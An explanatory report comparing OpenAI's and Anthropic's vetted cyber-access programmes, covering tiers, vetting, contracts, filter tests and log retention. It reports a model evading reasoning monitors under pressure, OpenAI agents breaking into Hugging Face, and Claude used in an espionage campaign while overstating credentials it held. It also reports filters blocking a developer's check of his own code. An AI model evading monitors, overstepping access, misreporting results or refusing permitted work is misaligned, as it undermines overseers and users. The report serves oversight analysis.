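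Organisations fill in a longer OpenAI form, now titled *Request Daybreak Access*. They identify the organisation and a contact, describe their relationship to OpenAI and explain the security work they plan to do. The person who submits the form then shows a government-issued identity document and gives basic company details. OpenAI reviews each request, and neither a purchase nor a commercial contract guarantees access to the specialised models.

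### What an enterprise signs

A company that submits the form also accepts the Participant Addendum, a contract that adds to its ordinary agreement with OpenAI. The terms described here are as of August 2026, and OpenAI may have revised them since.

The signer accepts the terms on the company's behalf and confirms that they have the authority and internal approvals to do so. They also state that the information on the form is accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge after proper inquiry, and agree to tell OpenAI immediately in writing if any of it stops being true. The company must go further and warrant that the information is correct "in all respects", with no allowance for honest mistakes. OpenAI treats a false answer or a failure to report a change as a material breach.

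The Addendum limits use to "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". It forbids Cyber Abuse, which includes unauthorised access, data theft, destructive software and help for sanctioned groups. It allows malware analysis, vulnerability research and planning for red-team exercises as long as they do not enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorisation or give practical help to an abuser.

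**Users.** Only the company's own personnel may use the access, and only if they have a valid need. OpenAI approves specific user accounts, organisation IDs and API keys (the codes that let other software call the model). The company is responsible for everything done with them. It may not share access with outsiders or sell it to them without OpenAI's written consent. The Addendum does not define "personnel", so it is unclear whether the term covers the freelancers that security consulting firms often bring in for a single job.

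**Incidents.** A company must tell OpenAI immediately if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has used its credentials without permission or used the access for an unapproved purpose. This covers stolen keys and rogue employees, but only if the company notices the misuse.

The Addendum allows responsible disclosure but does not require it. A customer that discovers a zero-day in another company's product has no duty under these terms to tell that company or OpenAI. Keeping quiet about the flaw apparently would not breach the terms, though passing it to a known criminal would. The lack of a disclosure requirement is surprising, since OpenAI justifies the programme by the flaws that defenders will fix. OpenAI has a separate policy for flaws it finds itself.

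**Suspension and audit.** OpenAI may, at its sole discretion, suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or impose new conditions. The Addendum provides no notice period or appeal. It also has no audit clause, so it gives OpenAI no express right to inspect a customer's offices, internal logs or client contracts. The power to demand documents partly makes up for this, since a customer that refuses can lose access. OpenAI can also review how customers use its service, as far as its stored records allow.

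If a company breaks the Addendum and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the company pays, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. Government bodies are exempt where the law forbids them to agree to this. Honest firms have good reason to fear unlimited liability, but criminals operating through shell companies probably don't.

Government work comes with extra terms that limit access to defensive work on an approved government mission, a government environment, or infrastructure that a government has confirmed as protected. A contractor may use this access for that work but not for its own corporate security or commercial products.

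### A tester, a client and a hostname

Suppose a hospital hires a two-person firm to attack its patient portal and report the weaknesses, and the firm wants to use OpenAI's models.

One of the partners completes the form, shows a passport and gives the company's details, which OpenAI can check against public records. Blue access would help the firm study the portal's source code, but OpenAI lists penetration testing of live systems among the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol refuses even without its filters, so the firm also has to apply for Red.

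The hospital then signs a letter authorising the test, which lists the systems the firm may attack and the dates of the test. OpenAI's rules allow users to work on systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, which the letter provides. But the Addendum does not require the firm to send the letter to OpenAI or to register each target.

It is also unclear whether the programme allows client work at all. According to the help page, trusted access is for internal use, and members may not use it for their customers or external users. This probably means that the firm's staff may run the test and hand over a report, but may not give the hospital a login or build the model into a service for clients. The page does not state this explicitly, so a careful firm would describe the client work in its application and get the answer in writing.

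Then the test starts, and someone types in the portal's hostname.

| Fact that matters | What the terms provide | What OpenAI takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who applied | Identity document and company details | That the document is genuine and belongs to the applicant |
| Who is using the account | Approved user IDs and secure sign-in | That the user still works for the firm and needs access |
| Whether the hospital agreed | A promise to do only authorised work | That the letter exists, is valid and has not expired |
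| Whether the target is in scope | The same promise | That the hostname belongs to the hospital and appears in the letter |
| Why the firm wants the result | A description of the intended use | That the firm will use the exploit only for the test |
| What happens to new flaws | No duty to report them | That the firm tells whoever can fix them |

Now suppose the firm is dishonest. It has the same passport, registered company and description of its work, but no letter from the hospital, which has never heard of it. Everything OpenAI checks at enrolment looks the same as before. OpenAI might discover the difference later if monitoring picks up something odd, or if the hospital detects the attack and complains.

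The identity check is still useful. It gives investigators a name to start with and makes it harder for users OpenAI has expelled to return. Many would-be attackers will also refuse to hand over a passport. But OpenAI can infer little about a user's intent from a real name, and nothing about whether the user has authority over a particular server.

OpenAI could close part of the gap by requiring proof that the target's owner has agreed. Companies that issue website certificates already ask applicants to place a code on the site to show they control it, and the hospital could do the same before a test. This would be awkward for tests that cover hundreds of machines, or that the hospital wants to keep secret from its own IT staff. Requiring proof would still be reasonable for attacks on live systems at the Red tier, where a false claim of permission does the most harm.

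### Astra and the Critical level

In August, OpenAI had to decide how to apply this arrangement to a much stronger model. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model the company had placed at that level.

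A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two unknown flaws. In another assessment, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when the computer's browser opened a web page file. OpenAI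 wrote the threshold, ran these evaluations and made the judgement, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a rating that delays its own product.

OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in stages. The public version, launched on 3 September, refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue. The company acknowledged that the safeguards would at first cause more trouble for legitimate users than it wanted.

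The public version depends heavily on those refusals. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers outside the model should stop some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. But a determined attacker can try many times, and the tests don't measure how much harm a successful attempt would do.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as high risk, so the company now uses account information to tighten safeguards as well as loosen them. The overview also describes automated monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, a precaution that became more pressing after OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling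 what it writes in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers push it to.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the monitors may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A user in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but when software calls the model through the API, the task stops.

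### The position in late 2026

It is unclear whether Daybreak Blue members have received Astra for advanced security work as planned. On 5 November, OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a version of Astra for security research, and made it available to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even those Astra does not refuse. If so, OpenAI offered selected users a better security model only two months after withholding Astra's full abilities from most users. The model came with new safeguards, including stricter identity and account requirements and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

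OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes a newer product, Daybreak Red Team, which lets agents test web applications inside set boundaries and controls which addresses they can reach. Both should help prevent accidents, such as an agent straying from the hospital's portal to a supplier's server. They are less effective against dishonest users, who can list the victim as an authorised target.

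Individuals have lost some access that companies still have. From 20 November they could no longer use Blue through the API, where their requests again met the usual refusals. They could still use Blue by signing in to Codex, or move to a business account. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced plans in the same email to train models on individuals' Blue sessions, then promised an opt-out after complaints. Justicz thinks OpenAI has also made Blue worse at finding vulnerabilities. Other security professionals told TechCrunch that such limits hinder their work while attackers use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

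Access has widened for governments and large firms. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, ENISA and the French, German and Polish cyber agencies among those with access to its models, and reports that Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak. Poland's cyber response team used the models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and the company has released fixes. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services.

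Some security companies are also allowed to do what the ordinary terms forbid. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a partner programme that lets approved firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products. This could bring those capabilities to organisations that would never apply for access themselves, but it puts another company between OpenAI and the person using the model. OpenAI had warned in April that it might know less about who was using the model, and why, when access ran through another company's platform.

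Google has also released a Gemini model for cybersecurity to vetted defenders only, so all three companies decide which defenders may use their specialised models. Google would have the same difficulty with the hospital's tester as OpenAI would.

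## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: three levels of access

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program from one level of access to three. Like OpenAI's Daybreak, the programme lets vetted users do security work that the company's filters would otherwise block. Anthropic names the documents that many applicants must produce, so they can roughly judge their chances before applying.

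### One level, from April to October

The programme began in April, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with classifiers that check requests for dangerous security work. According to Cycode, a security vendor that joined the programme, the classifiers blocked everyone from prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, which had little or no legitimate purpose. They also blocked dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but Anthropic would lift that block for approved members.

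AppSec Santa, a one-person newsletter on software security, gives an applicant's account from May. The author was studying a worm that had hijacked a tool made by the password manager Bitwarden. The worm searched infected computers for login tokens belonging to AI coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. When the author asked Claude Code how the worm collected and sent off the tokens, a filter blocked the request and linked to the programme. The author applied at noon, citing published analyses of the worm, and was approved by 3:27 p.m. Claude Code then gave a full technical answer to much the same question.

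The author thought even the first block was correct. This is one satisfied member's account, but it suggests the early check was quick and relied heavily on an applicant's public work.

Cycode's announcement claims access to the "full dual-use capabilities" of Claude, which sounds broader than what members got. Anthropic's approval email to a member at the firm Fintable, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), received on 2 September, limits the change in access to one Anthropic account and the uses described in the application. It also keeps the block on command-and-control infrastructure, the servers an attacker uses to direct hacked machines. Professional red teams build such servers too, so a single level of access suited them badly.

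### Mythos 5 without a prompt box

In August, before it changed the tiers, Anthropic widened the use of its restricted model, Mythos 5. It opened Mythos 5 scans to Claude Security customers and started working with security vendors to build the model into their products. Neither step let the new users write their own instructions to the model.

A Claude Security customer selects a code repository and gets a list of flaws. Each entry gives the type of weakness, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. Claude Code can help apply the fix using models the customer could already use, and a person has to approve every patch. Anthropic argued that misuse is most likely when someone can steer a model directly, and much less likely when they receive only a finished product such as a patch or an alert.

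That seems right for exploits, since a customer can't ask the scanner to write one. It is less convincing for the flaws themselves. A suggested patch shows where the weakness is, as wolfSSL's published fix did, and a skilled attacker could use that to develop an exploit. Anthropic says the scans cover code that the customer owns, but it does not explain in its announcement how it checks ownership.

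The October tiers went further by giving vetted users direct access to a Mythos model. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that all three tiers would include Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic later added Mythos 5.2. By then, filters did more than the choice of model to keep the strongest security capabilities from the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 is sold to the public, and Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the publicly sold Fable 5.2, with different safeguards.

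### What each tier allows

The programme's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), sets out the terms below, as they stood in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, attack detection, checking and confirming flaws | Also authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Also authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
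| Eligible applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations with in-house red teams, testing firms, government red teams | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids or flight systems |
| User limit | None by default; an individual's approval covers only that person | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Identity check, plus a business check for organisations; description of the work | Also proof of testing experience or standing, which varies by applicant | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
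| Security controls | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Also phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Also single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None set |

Anthropic prohibits some activity at every level:

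- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

The last item catches only people who state their intent. Red Team members also face automatic blocks on some actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), these include deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems.

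Anthropic tested the tiers' filters by giving Opus 5.5 ten CyScenarioBench challenges, with five attempts at each. Without approval, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they intervened at some point in 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked nothing, and 34 attempts succeeded.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) points out that this last result, 68%, is effectively the same as the model's score with no safeguards. For attacks of this kind, Anthropic therefore relies on approving the right Red Team members and on noticing misuse afterwards. Under Defense Access, only four attempts (8%) succeeded, but a dishonest member could keep trying. Anthropic ran the test itself on a small sample of ten challenges, and the results don't show what Specialized Access adds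 in practice.

### Why the rules cover keys as well as people

Anthropic approves people and companies, but anyone with a valid credential, such as a stolen API key, can use the access. Developers sometimes accidentally publish code containing API keys. The worm that AppSec Santa investigated shows that attackers already look for AI tools' credentials.

A thief could still produce many exploits with a key that expires after seven days, so Anthropic wants members to stop using stored keys altogether. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes the replacement. A program proves its identity through a system it already uses, such as its cloud provider, and receives a short-lived credential when it makes a request, so there is no permanent Anthropic key to steal. An attacker who controls the program could presumably still request credentials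 in its name.

Phishing-resistant sign-in protects people's accounts. A thief can trick an employee into typing a password and a texted code into a fake page, then enter both on the real one. A hardware security key prevents this because it responds only to the real site.

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant sign-in and no longer allows long-lived API keys. For the two higher tiers, the help page tells applicants to confirm that they replace API keys every seven days, but it tells administrators to turn the keys off. The second instruction probably takes precedence, because it appears among the steps for making the access work.

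Approval also doesn't automatically cover a whole company. Customers who use Anthropic's developer console divide their account into workspaces, each with its own members and credentials. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the reduced safeguards apply only in workspaces that an administrator has assigned to the programme and that meet its requirements. The default workspace doesn't qualify. If a bank put its red team in one workspace and its customer-service software in another, a key stolen from the customer-service workspace would not give access to the red team's.

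Seat limits restrict the number of people whose accounts could be stolen or misused. For the higher tiers, every administrator counts towards the limit, and a company that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces in the programme until it is back within the limit. A company with 74 testers and one administrator is at the Red Team limit of 75. If it appoints a second administrator, all its testers lose access, perhaps in the middle of a job. This is harsh, but it gives companies a strong reason to remove people who have left the team.

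Companies on cheaper plans have less control over which employees get access. On a Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, including those who don't do security work. Anthropic advises companies not to give those employees access, but Team customers cannot follow that advice.

### Working for customers

Approval covers internal use, meaning work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Anthropic also counts independent bug bounty research as internal, even though it involves the systems of other companies that have a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Security work that a member does for a customer, or for a product the customer uses, is external use and needs separate approval for each service or product.

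**Managed services.** Anthropic will consider a service in which the member's staff run the model and the customer receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed, such as a report or a patch. The customer never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output. The applicant explains how the service runs, gives a security contact and names a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week.

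In a **constrained product**, customers use a tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. A scanner with a start button and a fixed report format could qualify. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed these products as not yet open. By early December, Anthropic was accepting applications for those offering defensive work at the Defense Access level, provided data retention was on.

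**Unconstrained products.** Any other customer-facing product, such as one with a chat box that passes customers' instructions to the model, cannot yet be approved.

Without this separation, one approval could give access to thousands of people Anthropic hasn't vetted. Suppose a vetted vendor sells a security assistant for $50 a month and lets customers enter any prompt. A criminal who would fail Anthropic's checks could subscribe under a false name and ask for an exploit. The vendor might not check its customers closely, especially if they pay on time, and Anthropic would see the request come from an approved account.

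A constrained product makes misuse much harder, because a criminal can't ask for anything outside the tool's fixed task. A scanner could still help someone who feeds it stolen code, or open-source code that they have no intention of fixing. A careful vendor would have to control what customers submit as well as what they receive. A managed service adds a person who can ask why a customer wants a particular system examined. But that person works for the company the customer is paying, so they have a reason to accept an unconvincing answer.

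Security vendors advertise their membership. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* says that the access "sharpens" the company's Red Teammate product. Escape, whose platform consists entirely of offensive security tools, presents membership as access for its research. Cymulate tells customers that they will not interact with Anthropic's AI directly but will benefit from improvements to its platform. These announcements are sales material, so they are poor evidence of how well the programme works, even if they are accurate. They also show where internal and external use could become hard to separate. A vendor's researchers might develop an attack technique with Claude for internal purposes and later put it into a product that thousands of customers use.

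### Three applicants

**A lone bug hunter** can apply only for Defense Access. She needs a paid plan, a government-issued photo ID and a phone with a camera in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. She must also describe her work and accept the terms. A public bug bounty profile should help, because Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently. From 15 December she also needs phishing-resistant sign-in, which may mean buying a hardware key. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

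If she gets in, she can use the model to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Her work counts as internal use as long as she stays within the bounty's rules and is not working for a client. But the page lists exploit development under Red Team Access, and bounty programmes often pay more for a working exploit than for a suspected flaw. She would probably get help confirming the bug, then run into blocks when she tried to combine it with other bugs. Registering a company would not help much, because a new one-person firm would be unlikely to meet the Red Team criteria.

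**A two-person testing firm** without accreditation, like the one hired by the hospital in the OpenAI example, has two routes to Red Team Access. It can provide all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year

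Both partners therefore need certificates. Alternatively, the firm can submit a single document in its own name, and a recent credit in a CVE record is enough. Such a credit is surprisingly easy to get, because CVE records cover minor flaws in obscure software as well as serious ones, and AI models have made both easier to find. A credit shows that somebody at the firm can find a flaw, but it is little evidence of whether the firm gets permission before attacking.

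The firm must also have an Enterprise or API account and confirm that it meets the security controls. Some of these controls are awkward for a two-person firm, since the partners would presumably have to arrange background checks on themselves. Anthropic aims to finish reviews in two weeks, but warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. While it waits, the firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies.

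Red Team Access alone would not let the firm test the hospital. Because the hospital is a customer, the firm also needs approval for a managed service, which adds about a week. These terms are clearer than OpenAI's, which left it uncertain whether client work was allowed at all, but they share a weakness in how they check a client's consent. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but its list has no such item for testing firms. Members may test only systems they are authorised to assess, but the published criteria don't require the firm to show Anthropic the hospital's letter, and a redacted contract from last year proves only that one earlier client agreed.

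Anthropic's help page says that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, the top tier, even though power grids are among the systems that tier exists to test. Anthropic thinks Defense Access, the lowest tier, suits most operators. Their security staff spend most of their time investigating alarms and dealing with flaws, which Defense Access covers. Permission to attack grid equipment would add little to that work and would make their accounts more valuable to steal.

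If the operator has its own red team, it can apply for Red Team Access. It provides evidence of its security programme, such as a legal security obligation in its sector and its entry in the sector's registry. It gives the team's name, leader and approximate size. It also confirms that each test will have prior authorisation, and shows the team's skill through certificates, public work or a redacted report. If the operator relies on outside testers, the testing firm should apply instead.

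Specialized Access requires the operator to explain which authorised tests it can't do with Red Team Access. A team that simulates attacks on substation controls might have a good case, but it still could not cause physical damage, which is forbidden at every level. The US government takes part in reviewing each application, so an operator outside the US would need to accept this. There is no target date for a decision.

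The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic (2026) launched on 8 October, may suit the operator better. It offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to people protecting operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. An on-site engineer could help a utility with a small security team more than permission to write exploits would.

### Honest answers, slow reviews and false blocks

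Anthropic has to rely on applicants' honesty for many of the security controls. According to the help page, organisations attest that the controls are in place, although Help Net Security reports that applicants have to provide proof. Anthropic can check some of the controls itself, and its console keeps a workspace inactive until it meets the requirements, including those on API keys. Background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic are much harder to verify from outside. Random audits would help, particularly for the Red Team tier, where the filters had little effect in Anthropic's own test.

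Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the programme to the checks banks make on their customers. Banks verify identity, learn what normal activity looks like and examine risky customers more closely. The comparison is useful, but a bank handles the payment and usually has some record of who the other party is. Anthropic, by contrast, may see the address of a server under attack without knowing whether its owner has agreed to the attack.

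Anthropic also has wide discretion over who joins the program. The October version of the help page listed reasons for refusal, including the nature of an organisation's work and difficulty confirming its identity. Anthropic considers the laws where the organisation operates and the risk that the organisation could be forced to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but an applicant can't do much about the country it works in. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, and the page mentions no appeal.

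Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. It needs to act quickly against stolen or abusive accounts. But a testing firm that depends on the model could lose its main tool halfway through a contract because someone misread its logs. A published deadline for reviewing these decisions would reduce that risk without delaying suspensions.

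In October, Anthropic aimed to decide on each application or request more information within seven business days. It later set a two-day target for Defense applicants, but Red Team applicants now wait more than two weeks. A firm hired for a job that starts within a week cannot rely on getting Red Team approval in time, and the Defense Access it may receive while waiting blocks most of the attack work it was hired to do.

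Anthropic warns members of every tier that the filters may still block permitted work after approval. In the September approval email, it told members who were blocked to check that they were using the right account and then send details through a form, but it did not say how soon it would reply. A correct answer the next day would be too late for someone investigating a live break-in.

The filters can also stop people doing basic security work. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code in November to look for simple flaws in his own project. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work and directed him to an exemption programme. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. KIberblick notes that this is one person's experience and that the developer did not name the Claude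 model, although his post received more than 500 points on the discussion site Hacker News.

Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows users to do security research on their own systems. In October, its help page listed finding flaws in their own source code among the tasks open to every user, but the early December version mentions only reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging alerts. The developer might have qualified for Defense Access, but it seems excessive to ask a product engineer for a passport and a selfie before he can check his own work.

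## Usage records: what is kept, who reads it and what it has caught

Anthropic and OpenAI cannot confirm that a vetted user has permission to attack a given system, so they also rely on stored sessions to detect misuse. One of the fullest public examples predates both access programmes. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

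### The GTG-1002 investigation

The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attack went on long enough for Anthropic to detect it, and investigators spent the next ten days working out how far it reached. They confirmed a handful of break-ins, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and shared information with the authorities.

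By then the attackers had taken user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data. At one technology company they had Claude search the databases and sort what it found by intelligence value. Anthropic also saw signs that the group had passed its continuing access to other teams. Banning the accounts could not undo any of this. A stolen password works until the victim changes it, so the notice probably mattered more to the victims than the ban did.

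The usage records helped Anthropic work out whom to notify and how the group had worked. At the peak, Claude was carrying out several operations per second, far too many for a person to direct one by one, and Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the tactical work. The records also showed that Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The investigators used Claude to help analyse the data because there was so much of it.

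Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so readers cannot tell how long it ran before anyone noticed. Anthropic's example of a database theft suggests that detection has to be fast. The theft took the model two to six hours and the human operator five to twenty minutes. A reviewer who opened the session the next morning could help identify the victim but would be too late to stop the theft.

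Security researchers outside Anthropic criticised the report for publishing so little evidence. It does not name the victims or explain the attribution to China. It also omits the indicators of compromise that such reports usually contain, like the internet addresses of the attackers' servers, which other organisations could have looked for in their own logs. Some of these omissions are easy to defend, because victims may not want publicity and the group mostly used common open-source tools, so listing the tools would not have helped much. But Anthropic could probably have published server addresses without exposing any victim. Readers have only Anthropic's word for the attribution, the number of break-ins and the 80–90% estimate.

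Anthropic has continued to publish reports of this kind. A catalogue run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer lists 37 labels like GTG-1002 under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. This suggests that Anthropic is still finding cases through its records, but the labels alone don't show how many involved hacking or how much harm was done before they were found.

### From a request to a restricted account

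An investigation like this needs stored sessions, and until June 2026 Anthropic kept very few from business customers with zero data retention. That changed on 9 June, when the company released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* introduced a category for models powerful enough to need extra safeguards, and the company began keeping all prompts and outputs from those models for at least 30 days. Nothing changed for consumer and ordinary business accounts, because Anthropic already stored their sessions.

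Suppose a penetration tester sends a request to one of these models on 1 November. Anthropic stores the request and the answer, and automated systems examine them, individually and alongside other requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the session by default. If nothing flags the session, Anthropic deletes it after 30 days, on 1 December.

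If a classifier flags the session, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it. The system records each access in a log that reviewers cannot change or suppress. The flag may be a false alarm. If the reviewer confirms that the tester was attacking somebody without permission, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the tester's access to the security programme, or ban the account, as it did in 2025. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a flagged session for up to two years, even if the customer has zero data retention.

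Because of the 30-day limit, investigators can usually read a session only if someone becomes suspicious fairly soon. If the tester's victim discovers the break-in in January and traces it to 1 November, Anthropic will have deleted the record of the session unless a classifier flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

Anthropic stores unflagged sessions because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example from OpenAI, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A defender could ask either question, but the two together look more suspicious, although a penetration tester might well ask both.

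Anthropic lost some business because of the rule. Many customers with zero data retention declined to use Fable 5, even though they could turn on storage for a single workspace and leave the others unchanged, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt the company if rivals did not adopt a similar one.

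### Who is exempt, and the gap on Amazon Bedrock

Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, whichever of the programme's models they use. This includes Opus 5.5, which other customers can use with zero data retention.

An organisation that Anthropic has exempted from retention on its Fable or Mythos models can also use the security programme without retention, as long as the work is internal. Anthropic tells eligible organisations directly and does not publish its criteria or a list of those organisations.

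This leaves a gap in monitoring. In Anthropic's test, its filters blocked nothing under Red Team Access, so an exempt company with that access would face few blocks and leave few records. Anthropic could still keep any session that its automated systems flagged, but it could not search weeks of unflagged requests for a pattern. Even if the company were a well-run bank that deserved the trust, an attacker who took over one of its accounts would benefit from the same exemption.

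On Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to models from several developers, only organisations with a retention exemption can currently use the Cyber Verification Program. The programme normally requires that a person be able to review automated flags, which Bedrock does not yet support. Amazon keeps the retained data on Bedrock, so Anthropic's reviewers presumably cannot open it. Anthropic has excused exempt organisations from this review, but a security team without an exemption cannot join through Bedrock even if it is willing to let Anthropic review its sessions.

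Google's cloud platform also stores retained data in its own environment, but it gives customers a setting that shares data with Anthropic. Programme members have to turn this setting on for each model and location they use. Bedrock customers without an exemption can wait for Anthropic's new system, ask for an exemption or use the model through another platform.

### What changes if customers hold the data

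The new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would let an organisation keep the records in its own cloud account, hold the encryption keys and decide who may read the data. Anthropic's automated systems would still examine a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that flags would go directly to the customer and that no Anthropic employee would have to review them.

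Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to design the system, many of them in regulated industries. Some said that only their own staff could lawfully read certain material, such as privileged legal documents. Others said that letting another company hold their data would mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts. Customer-held storage should solve most of these problems. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who use their own cloud storage pay the provider for it.

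Customers that receive the alerts also need staff to review them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank already has people watching for security alarms at night, but a smaller company might not see a weekend alert until Monday.

The arrangement should work well when someone steals a customer's API key, because the customer gets the warning, knows better than Anthropic which activity is normal, and has a strong reason to act. It works badly when the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's investigators in the GTG-1002 case had no reason to protect the people behind the accounts, but under the new system a dishonest testing firm would receive the alert about its own attack. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether it would also see the alert, or what it would do if the customer ignored it.

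Careful eligibility checks could reduce this danger, since the system is for established organisations. They would help less against a rogue employee on the team that reads the alerts. Anthropic could deal with both problems by receiving a short notice, without the prompts, of every serious flag and requiring the customer to respond.

Anthropic planned to phase in the system from autumn 2026 and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime. The system was still not generally available in early December.

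### OpenAI's rules for its approved users

OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. These logs can contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Eligible business customers can apply for zero data retention.

OpenAI's contract for approved security users has no clause on retention or monitoring, so the ordinary rules presumably apply. Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, but customers can have both through separate arrangements, according to OpenAI's help page. In April, OpenAI warned that its more permissive cyber models might place extra limits on customers with zero data retention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense*.

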